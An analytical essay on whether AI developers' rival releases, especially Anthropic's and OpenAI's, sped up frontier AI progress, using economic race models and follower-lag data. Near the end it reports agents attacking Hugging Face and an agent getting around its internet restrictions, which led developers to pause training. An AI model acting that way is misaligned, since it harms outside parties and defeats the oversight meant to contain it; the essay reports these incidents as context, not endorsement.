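According to *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, Jeff Dean urged Google's research division to pool the computing power of its separate projects and train one giant model after OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. Google's leaders did not adopt the idea until after ChatGPT. Hao also reports that researchers at Meta asked for similar resources, but their leaders were uninterested, so the researchers gathered what computing power they could on their own. Mark Zuckerberg committed the company fully only after ChatGPT.

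If OpenAI had released ChatGPT alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, Google's "code red" would probably have come that month instead of in December 2022. If everything that followed, including the merger with DeepMind and the work on Gemini, had been delayed by the same 104 days, Google would have released Gemini Ultra in late May 2024 instead of early February. That would have been a substantial delay for Google, but OpenAI and Anthropic had models at least as good by then, so the frontier would have been delayed only if Google's progress was speeding up the other two.

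### Two models of investment

Karnofsky described two ways ChatGPT's release date could have affected the money and people entering the field. In one, ChatGPT generated so much excitement that the only remaining limit was time, because companies needed months to hire people, raise money and order chips. In the other, investors respond to the best AI they can see, so GPT-4 would have brought in the money whether or not ChatGPT had come first. He guessed the truth was somewhere in between, partly because revenue depends on both time and capability.

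The two models give very different results if ChatGPT comes out 104 days later and GPT-4 on the same day as before:

| | Time model | Capability model |
|---|---|---|
| What determines investment | Time since ChatGPT's launch | The best AI that investors can see |
| Investment after March 2023 | Stays about 104 days behind | Soon returns to its actual level |
| Lasting delay to the technology | Up to 104 days | Only what the missing winter's money would have achieved |

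GPT-3's history is evidence that technical capability alone did not attract large investments. Developers could use GPT-3 from 2020, and OpenAI was selling GPT-3.5 models before it put one into ChatGPT, a free chatbot. According to Hao, companies and investors generally did not put enormous sums into larger models until ChatGPT came out. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for such a project without a clear picture of the product and its use. Investors evidently also needed to see people using the technology.

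The time model has problems too. If OpenAI had launched its first chatbot on GPT-4, the product would have been much better, and investors might have moved faster to make up for the late start. The largest deal of that winter, Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment in OpenAI, was also under negotiation before ChatGPT launched. Newspapers reported the talks in October 2022, and the investment became public in January 2023. ChatGPT may still have improved OpenAI's terms.

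The time model is most convincing for chips, because chip makers need many months to expand production. If the rush of orders had started 104 days later, the expansion would probably have started later too. But overall, the lasting delay would probably have been well under 104 days, because some of the most important spending was already on its way and GPT-4 would have prompted much of the rest.

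Karnofsky's point about policymakers turned out to matter less than he suggested. ChatGPT brought forward political attention to AI, and earlier attention could have led to earlier limits on AI companies. But the American commitments of July 2023 were voluntary. President Biden's executive order that October required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. By Epoch AI's estimates, no developer released a model above that threshold while the order was in force. US regulation therefore did little to slow the frontier in those years, and introducing it a few months earlier or later would have changed little.

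### Why a compounding effect needs a lasting cause

A head start in AI investment can stay the same length even as the extra money it brings keeps growing, which makes the head start seem to compound. Suppose investment doubles every year and the boom starts three months early. On any later date, investment will be about 19% higher than it would have been. That is an extra $1.9 billion when it would have been $10 billion, and an extra $19 billion when it would have been $100 billion. But investment still reaches every level exactly three months early.

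A three-month head start still brings later advances forward by three months even if AI speeds up AI research, as long as the speed of progress depends only on how advanced the field already is. The gain shrinks if progress also depends on things with their own schedule, such as new power stations, because the field will need them sooner but still have to wait for them.

Transformative AI would therefore arrive more than three months early only if something sped up the field for years. If it was ten years away and competition sped up all progress towards it by 5%, it would arrive nearly six months early. If the 5% speedup lasted only one year, it would arrive less than three weeks early.

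The critic argued that each new feature pressures rivals to find another, which speeds up the whole field. If that pressure made research permanently faster, earlier products would mean earlier technology. But the evidence from 2022 and 2023 is about when OpenAI released products, and it is good only for ChatGPT. There is no sign that Claude's longer context window caused OpenAI to discover anything sooner.

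A similar argument followed the release of Claude 3 in March 2024. One commenter guessed that it would bring OpenAI's next generation of models forward by about three months, and tentatively expected the effects of successive releases to compound because each attracts more investment. Another thought that Anthropic had done a lot of harm by driving the race, but doubted that Claude 3 had added much. OpenAI released GPT-5 seventeen months after Claude 3, and nobody knows whether it would have taken three months longer without Claude 3.

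Anthropic could have had a more lasting effect if its example led other people to found competitors, which would go on adding pressure for years. Some people have suggested Inflection and xAI as examples, while others think ChatGPT would have been enough to get them started. Inflection started in early 2022, after Anthropic but before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT cannot explain its founding. Musk started xAI in 2023, when ChatGPT was a far more obvious reason. Neither date shows that Anthropic's example led to the company's founding.

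How much an early start speeds up later progress also depends on what limits the field. An assessment of OpenAI from about the same time as the critic's comment compared two deliberately extreme cases. In the first, the price of computing alone determines when advanced AI arrives, so releasing a model early gives people something to study but does not change that date. In the second, progress depends on a series of discoveries, and making one early brings the rest forward. The assessment leaned towards the second case, and estimated by eye that OpenAI had brought systems like ChatGPT forward by three to seven years.

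That estimate covers years of research at OpenAI, including GPT-3. The two-week rush in November 2022 mattered much less, even if only discoveries count. DeepMind had already published the main ideas behind a chatbot like ChatGPT when it described Sparrow that September. Other companies mainly learned from ChatGPT that hundreds of millions of people might want a chatbot.

### Anthropic's founders before Anthropic

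By 2025, some critics were making the broader charge that Anthropic's founders had acted as "moderate accelerationists" since their time at OpenAI. Dario Amodei had helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 there. In January 2020, he and several other future founders published research on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance changes regularly with its size, data and training compute. According to Hao, Amodei then insisted on using all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer for GPT-3, when people considered a few dozen chips a lot for one model. Other OpenAI researchers had wanted to scale up more gradually.

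In Hao's account, Amodei argued that OpenAI should build large models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that it would have time to make them safe. The 2025 critics thought this had failed, because OpenAI was soon selling access to GPT-3 and competitors could learn what to try from its publications. The critics also rejected the defence that somebody else would have scaled up language models anyway, because Google's and Meta's leaders held back even after seeing GPT-3.

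This is a stronger case for acceleration than anything in the exchange of 2023, because it concerns the research itself. But OpenAI was probably less alone than it implies. Before OpenAI described GPT-3, Google had published a chatbot called Meena with 2.6 billion parameters, and Microsoft had announced a language model with 17 billion, about eleven times as many as GPT-2. Both were much smaller than GPT-3, but Google and Microsoft were clearly building larger language models too.

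The charge also does little to support the claim that *Anthropic* sped up the field, because the critic's comparison leaves out the work its founders would have done if they had never started the company. They might well have stayed at OpenAI and kept building larger models, and OpenAI would then have had more of the people behind GPT-3 working there in 2021 and 2022. Hao reports that they left partly because they distrusted Sam Altman and wanted more control, so some might have gone elsewhere.

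Anthropic seems to have published no estimate of its own effect on the speed of AI progress. In March 2023, the company said it did not want to speed up progress. A pitch to investors that leaked the next month described a plan to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. The pitch estimated the training compute on the order of 10^25 FLOP, about half of what Epoch AI later estimated for GPT-4, so the plan was less ambitious than it sounded. Start-ups also have reason to sound ambitious when raising money, but the plan is still hard to reconcile with an intention to stay behind the leader.

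### Less care, more hostility, or worse leaders

Some people who worry about Anthropic's influence now think speed is not the main problem. According to one argument from March 2025, Anthropic probably still shortens the time to very advanced AI a little, because only two or three companies really compete with OpenAI at the frontier and each gives it some reason to release products with less testing. But Anthropic reveals little of its research. On this account, it did not give away much about reasoning models until OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had already made the approach well known.

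According to the same argument, Anthropic does more harm through the kind of race it encourages. When another serious company openly aims for AI that can improve itself and talks about gaining a durable advantage, other companies and governments may conclude that they have to win. The race could become more hostile without becoming faster. This is plausible, and it doesn't require converting release dates into months of technical progress. But the effect is even harder to measure, and in 2023 OpenAI and Google both had their own reasons to race.

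Anthropic's defenders usually concede some acceleration and ask who would have led the field instead. In 2026, one defender compared the present with a world in which only OpenAI and Google DeepMind were at the frontier. They asked whether developers in that world would have worked as closely with Britain's AI Security Institute, or done as much research on models deliberately trained to misbehave. They were uncertain whether Anthropic had been good for the world overall. Such benefits could justify an acceleration of a few months, but they aren't evidence that the acceleration didn't happen.

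Other defenders doubt that a delay would have been useful. They argue that much of the safety research done before large language models was a dead end, because researchers imagined systems quite unlike the ones developers later built, and that an earlier ChatGPT gave them the right thing to study sooner. This is a better defence of OpenAI's early models than of the rush to release ChatGPT in November 2022, since safety researchers could already study GPT-3, and those at Anthropic had Claude.

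Karnofsky later joined Anthropic. In a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, he argued that competitors would be delighted if the company dropped out of the race, because they would have a better chance of winning and could more easily recruit people who want to work at the frontier. But a company could be pleased to lose a rival and still slow down, as the critic expected OpenAI to do. Karnofsky's point about recruitment is a better reply, because Anthropic's researchers could have joined OpenAI and made its models improve faster, even if its managers felt less need to hurry.

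## How long the delay from one missing developer would have been

Economists have studied a simpler version of this question since the 1970s, mostly to learn whether an industry with more firms invents things sooner. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) modeled identical firms racing for one invention. Each firm pays for a chance of success, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. A firm's chance of succeeding in the next month doesn't depend on how long it has been trying.

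If n developers each succeed at an average rate of λ, the average wait for the first success is:

average wait = 1 / (nλ)

Without one developer, the wait is 1 / ((n − 1)λ), which is longer by a fraction of 1 / (n − 1). Losing one developer of two doubles the wait, losing one of three adds 50%, and losing one of ten adds 11%.

This explains much of the disagreement between the critic and Karnofsky. In a field of two, losing either developer matters a great deal, but losing one of the nine that had a system in outside use in June 2023 adds only 12.5% to the wait for the next level. However, the nine plainly weren't equally likely to reach that level first, so the 12.5% figure doesn't apply.

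### Whether the others would have made up the loss

The formula keeps each developer's effort fixed. In Loury's full model, firms choose how much to spend, and each spends less when it has more rivals because it is less likely to win. The first success still comes sooner with more firms. If one firm is missing, the others spend more and make up part of the lost effort.

In *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, Lee and Wilde (1980) changed Loury's assumption about costs and got the opposite result about spending. Loury's firms pay all their costs at the start, while Lee and Wilde's also pay a running cost until one firm wins. A crowded race will probably end soon, so a firm can spend at a high rate without expecting to do so for long. Each firm therefore spends more when it has more rivals, which is close to what the critic believed about OpenAI.

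If one of three developers is missing and the other two keep working at the same speed, the wait is 50% longer. If they respond by working 10% faster, it is 36% longer, and if they slow down by 10%, it is 67% longer.

It is hard to say which version describes language models better, because developers pay salaries and chip rents for as long as they stay in the race, as in Lee and Wilde's version, but also commit large sums to chips in advance, as in the other. Both versions unrealistically give the whole prize to the winner, whereas the second and third developers to reach GPT-4's level could still sell their models.

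Gilbert's *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006) surveyed this literature and found no prediction about competition and innovation that holds under all conditions. Competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate when inventors can keep others from using their inventions and weakens it when they can't, though Gilbert notes important exceptions to both. OpenAI could keep GPT-4's details secret but could not stop anyone from training an equivalent model.

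Gilbert also explains an argument by the economist Kenneth Arrow that resembles the critic's. A monopolist gains less from a new invention than a firm in a competitive industry, because part of the new profit replaces profit it was already making. Without rivals, OpenAI might likewise have been content to keep selling ChatGPT. But OpenAI introduced its paid subscription only in February 2023, so it had little income to protect when it released GPT-4. The argument fits Google much better, since a chatbot threatened its advertising.

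### Leaders and followers

The expected delay from removing a developer at random is an average of two very different outcomes. Suppose three equal developers would take 12 months on average to produce the first success. Two would take 18 months on average, so the expected delay is six months. In two cases out of three, one of the other developers would have succeeded first anyway, so the absence causes no delay. In the remaining third of cases, the missing developer would have been first, and the field waits another 18 months on average for the next success.

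We know which developer led in 2023, so the delay doesn't need to be averaged over possible leaders. Without the leader, progress at the frontier would have been delayed by the whole follower lag, while the absence of a follower would have caused no direct delay. The table calculates the delay from the actual dates, using either GPT-4's lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index or Google's release of Gemini Ultra, which has no value on the index.

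| Missing developer | Level | Next developer to reach it | Direct delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Anthropic, March 2023 | 104 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Google, February 2024, or Anthropic, about three weeks later | 331 or 352 days |
| Anthropic | ChatGPT or GPT-4 | None needed, since OpenAI was first | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | OpenAI, April 2024 | 40 days |

The 40 days in the last row are worth very little, because Claude 3 Opus was only a third of a point above GPT-4.

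Customers would have noticed Anthropic's absence sooner than frontier researchers would. In Epoch AI's data, the next developer to pass GPT-4 after Anthropic was Google, with Gemini 1.5 Pro on 14 May 2024. Without Anthropic, customers who wanted an alternative at that level might have waited up to 75 days longer, or no longer at all if Gemini Ultra was already good enough.

So the critic's claim about Anthropic depends entirely on competitive pressure. A follower has changed a leader's plans before. In 1998 the company Celera Genomics announced that it would sequence the human genome before the publicly funded Human Genome Project. The project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and sharply increased its pace in 1999, as Doraszelski (2003) recounts in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*. Celera still completed a draft first, in 2000.

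Judging by the target dates alone, Celera's challenge sped up the Human Genome Project, which already had the lead, by two years. The rumour about Claude led OpenAI to release ChatGPT at most about three and a half months earlier than it otherwise would have, and GPT-4 seems to have come out on schedule.

Doraszelski used the genome race to show what older models had left out. In Loury's model, a firm's past work doesn't affect its chance of making the discovery, so no firm can be ahead. Other models divide the race into stages or count each firm's experience, and in some of these the follower gives up. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* shows that any head start, however small, keeps the follower out if both firms would lose money by racing all the way to the discovery. The follower's absence would make no difference to such a race. Google and Anthropic didn't drop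 out after GPT-4, probably because second place was still worth a great deal.

In Doraszelski's own model, a firm's rate of success, h, depends on both present and past work:

h = αu + γz^ψ

Here u is the firm's current effort, z is the knowledge it has accumulated, and α, γ and ψ are constants. A firm tends to reduce its effort as its knowledge grows, because its past work already gives it a good chance of success. The follower eventually works harder than the leader. When a rival gains knowledge, a firm with a lot of knowledge works harder, while one with little works less.

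The critic's mechanism therefore exists in this model, since OpenAI had plenty of knowledge and would work harder in response to Anthropic's progress. But Doraszelski's simulations suggest that a firm's effort depends more on its own knowledge than on its rivals' progress.

### Less care instead of more speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI developers in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

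Unlike Loury's firms, the teams in this model care about who wins, and their enmity measures how much. At an enmity of 0, a team values a rival's safe success as much as its own. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can afford this much safety:

safety = lead over the second team / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, because if it chose any higher, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. If the second team did not exist and the third was 0.4 behind, the leader would choose 0.8, making a disaster much less likely.

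In this model, a close follower's absence slows the leader, because the leader uses its larger margin to take more care, while the absence of a team further back changes nothing. This supports the critic's view that OpenAI could worry about one company in particular, even in a large field. But the model does not measure time in months, so it cannot be used to estimate how long a delay Anthropic's absence would have caused. It also assumes that the first team to finish wins everything, which makes rivals far more threatening than they were to OpenAI when it released GPT-4.

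### Why a year is too short for OpenAI

The time followers took to match the leader does not equal the delay that the leader's absence would have caused, because the followers did not work independently of the leader. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so if OpenAI had never existed, Anthropic probably would not have either, and Claude 3 Opus could not have replaced GPT-4.

Google released Gemini Ultra 435 days after the launch of ChatGPT, which had alarmed Google's leaders. Without OpenAI, they would have needed another reason to hurry, and if that reason had come later, Gemini probably would have too.

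Funding raises a similar problem, because Mistral's first investors already had GPT-4 as a working example of what they were paying for. The company's quick progress is therefore weak evidence of how fast it could have developed its models without OpenAI.

For these reasons, a year is better treated as the minimum delay in reaching GPT-4's level if OpenAI had never existed. The delay could easily have been two or three years. A shorter delay is more plausible if OpenAI had existed until the summer of 2022 and then closed, because GPT-3 would already have been public and hundreds of people who knew how to build such models would have been looking for jobs.

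### Why the loss of a developer is partly temporary

A developer's staff, chips and investors don't disappear from the world when the developer does. The simple formula can include this. Suppose the other developers take over a share φ of the missing developer's resources and use them equally well. The wait then grows by:

(1 − φ) / (n − 1 + φ)

| Number of developers | Nothing passes on | Half passes on | Everything passes on |
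|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 10 | 11% | 5% | 0% |

The share of a missing developer's resources that would have gone to its competitors varies by resource. Chips are easy to reassign because another customer can rent them the next day. Investors might have put their money into a different AI company or into something other than AI. Some researchers would have joined a competitor, but others might have worked only for a company that shared their concerns about safety.

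If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, much of what they contributed to Anthropic would have gone to other developers, mostly to OpenAI, the leader. They left around the end of 2020, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, about 20 months later. If their presence had made OpenAI's research just 5% faster over that period, GPT-4 would have been ready a month earlier.

The 5% is only an illustration, and the effect could have been smaller, because the founders' distrust of Altman might have led to more arguments and less research. But even a small effect counts against the critic's argument. Without Anthropic as a rival, OpenAI could have released ChatGPT later but finished GPT-4 earlier.

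Resources may also achieve more when one developer has all of them. Loury allows for a firm's first investments to bring increasing returns, although returns eventually diminish. A leading model needs a lot of compute in a single training run, so two developers with half the chips each might take longer to reach the frontier than one developer with all of them. φ could then be greater than 1, in which case losing a developer would speed up the field.

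### Would somebody else have had the idea?

Many famous inventions had more than one inventor. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent only hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office, according to a Brian Potter passage reposted by (Roughly) Daily (2025). In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once the necessary conditions are in place and does not depend on any one person.

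The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961 and proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", meaning that more than one person would make them. Many of Henry Cavendish's findings, for example, were unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. Merton thought the discoveries with only one discoverer were the ones that needed explaining, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*. Merton (1963) observed that scientists, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all kept pointing out multiple discoveries for a century and a half.

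But a list of examples can't show how common independent discovery is. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, collected studies that tried to count it:

- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career. But only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5% per project.
- In structural biology between 1999 and 2017, separate teams worked on the same or closely related proteins in 2.9% of cases.
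- The US patent office made 1,329 decisions between 1998 and 2014 in disputes over who had invented something first. That is about 0.02% of the successful patent applications from the relevant years.

Clancy then calculates how long it might take for someone else to make the same discovery. If the chance that somebody else publishes a given idea is 2% to 3% a year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will have done so after 20 years. The average wait at those rates would be 33 to 50 years, whereas another developer matched GPT-4 in about one year.

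These figures cover ordinary research, and Clancy thinks independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be important. The wait for a language model should also be shorter because a rival doesn't have to repeat OpenAI's work exactly. Developers can reach the same capability level with different data, model sizes and tuning methods.

Chatbots at ChatGPT's level look like a good example of multiple discovery. By autumn 2022 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had a strong language model and a working chatbot, and nobody could have copied ChatGPT, because it was not yet public. Their work was only partly independent, though, because all three had seen GPT-3 and used Google's transformer design.

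GPT-4 is a weaker example because no other developer announced a model of its size before seeing either ChatGPT or GPT-4. Before ChatGPT, most companies that could afford to train very large language models did not think the idea was worth betting on, so it may have been closer to one of Clancy's ordinary research ideas than it seems in hindsight.

Researchers who cannot see each other's work may not duplicate it at all. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when citations to work from the enemy side fell by 85% and the two sides' papers grew less similar in topic each year. Without OpenAI, the field could also have turned to other topics. DeepMind, for example, might have spent more of its effort on systems that play games. If so, the delay in reaching GPT-4's level would have depended mainly on when somebody decided to try.

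### Shorter lags in 2025 and 2026

No developer has since led for as long as OpenAI did with GPT-4. These are some of the follower lags in Epoch AI's data, meaning the time until another developer released a model that scored at least as high.

| Leading model | Developer | Released | Next developer to reach its score | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | Anthropic | 352 |
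| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | OpenAI | 84 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | Google | 104 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | Google | 216 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | OpenAI | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 2026 | Anthropic | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | Anthropic | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | None by 1 September | At least 84 |

The median lag is 90 days for the 16 models that took the lead after GPT-4 and have since been matched. Small differences in score can change a lag greatly. Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of o3 after 84 days, a difference well within the margin of error, but the lag in the table is 216 days because no other developer scored higher than o3 until Google did.

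Removing one leader would therefore have delayed the frontier by about a quarter as long as removing OpenAI would have in 2023. But the loss of capability would have been about 60% as large, because the leaders were improving faster. Epoch AI estimates the pace at about 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At those rates, a 352-day delay in 2023 would have meant a loss of about 5.8 points, and the later 90-day delay a loss of about 3.5.

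More developers were also close behind. The next table shows the other main developers' best models by August 2026 and when the frontier had first reached the same score:

| Developer | Best model | Released | Frontier reached its score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | March 2026 | 4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | August 2026 | March 2026 | 5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | March 2026 | 5 |
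| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | February 2026 | 6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | February 2026 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | August 2026 | February 2026 | 6 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | November 2025 | 7 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | December 2024 | 16 |

Without OpenAI and Anthropic, the best model in August 2026 would have been Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. It scored slightly below OpenAI's best model of early March. By this score, losing both leaders would have set the frontier back by about five months, less than half the delay from losing OpenAI alone in 2023. The caution about copying applies even more strongly here, because the remaining developers could all study the leaders' products and imitate their methods.

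Open-weight models have also been catching up faster. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was the first to pass GPT-4 on the index, after 497 days. An open-weight model from Alibaba passed o1 after 220 days, and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 passed GPT-5 after about eight months. Kimi K3 passed the model that led in early February 2026 after just over five months. These figures use the models' launch dates, but developers sometimes publish the weights later.

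### When developers stepped back

Inflection's withdrawal is the closest thing to a real test of how losing a developer affects progress. After Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024, progress at the frontier did not visibly slow. By 20 June, OpenAI had set two new records on the Epoch index and Anthropic had set one. The leader-follower distinction predicts this, since Inflection had never led.

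The Inflection case also shows that a missing developer's resources can take a long time to become useful elsewhere. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff at once and already had plenty of chips, but it did not release its own large general-purpose language model, MAI-1-preview, until August 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading developers, both paused some of their work in summer 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training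 and tool use by its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

These pauses are poor tests of what happens when a developer is missing, because OpenAI and Anthropic kept their staff and chips and could expect to resume. Their pauses also came close together, so it would be hard to isolate one company's effect on the other. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later that month, but both companies had probably done most of the training before they paused. Any effect on the frontier would show up in later models.

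If the leading developer alone pauses, the frontier does not advance until the next developer catches up, so the direct delay cannot exceed the leader's lead. At the median lag from 2024 to 2026, the maximum delay is about three months, however long the pause lasts.

Anthropic used similar reasoning in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped on their own, less careful ones would set the pace.

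This conclusion was convenient for a company with products to sell, but the arithmetic supports it for direct effects. The arithmetic leaves out the effect the critic cared about, that competitors might also slow down if Anthropic stopped trying to catch up with them.
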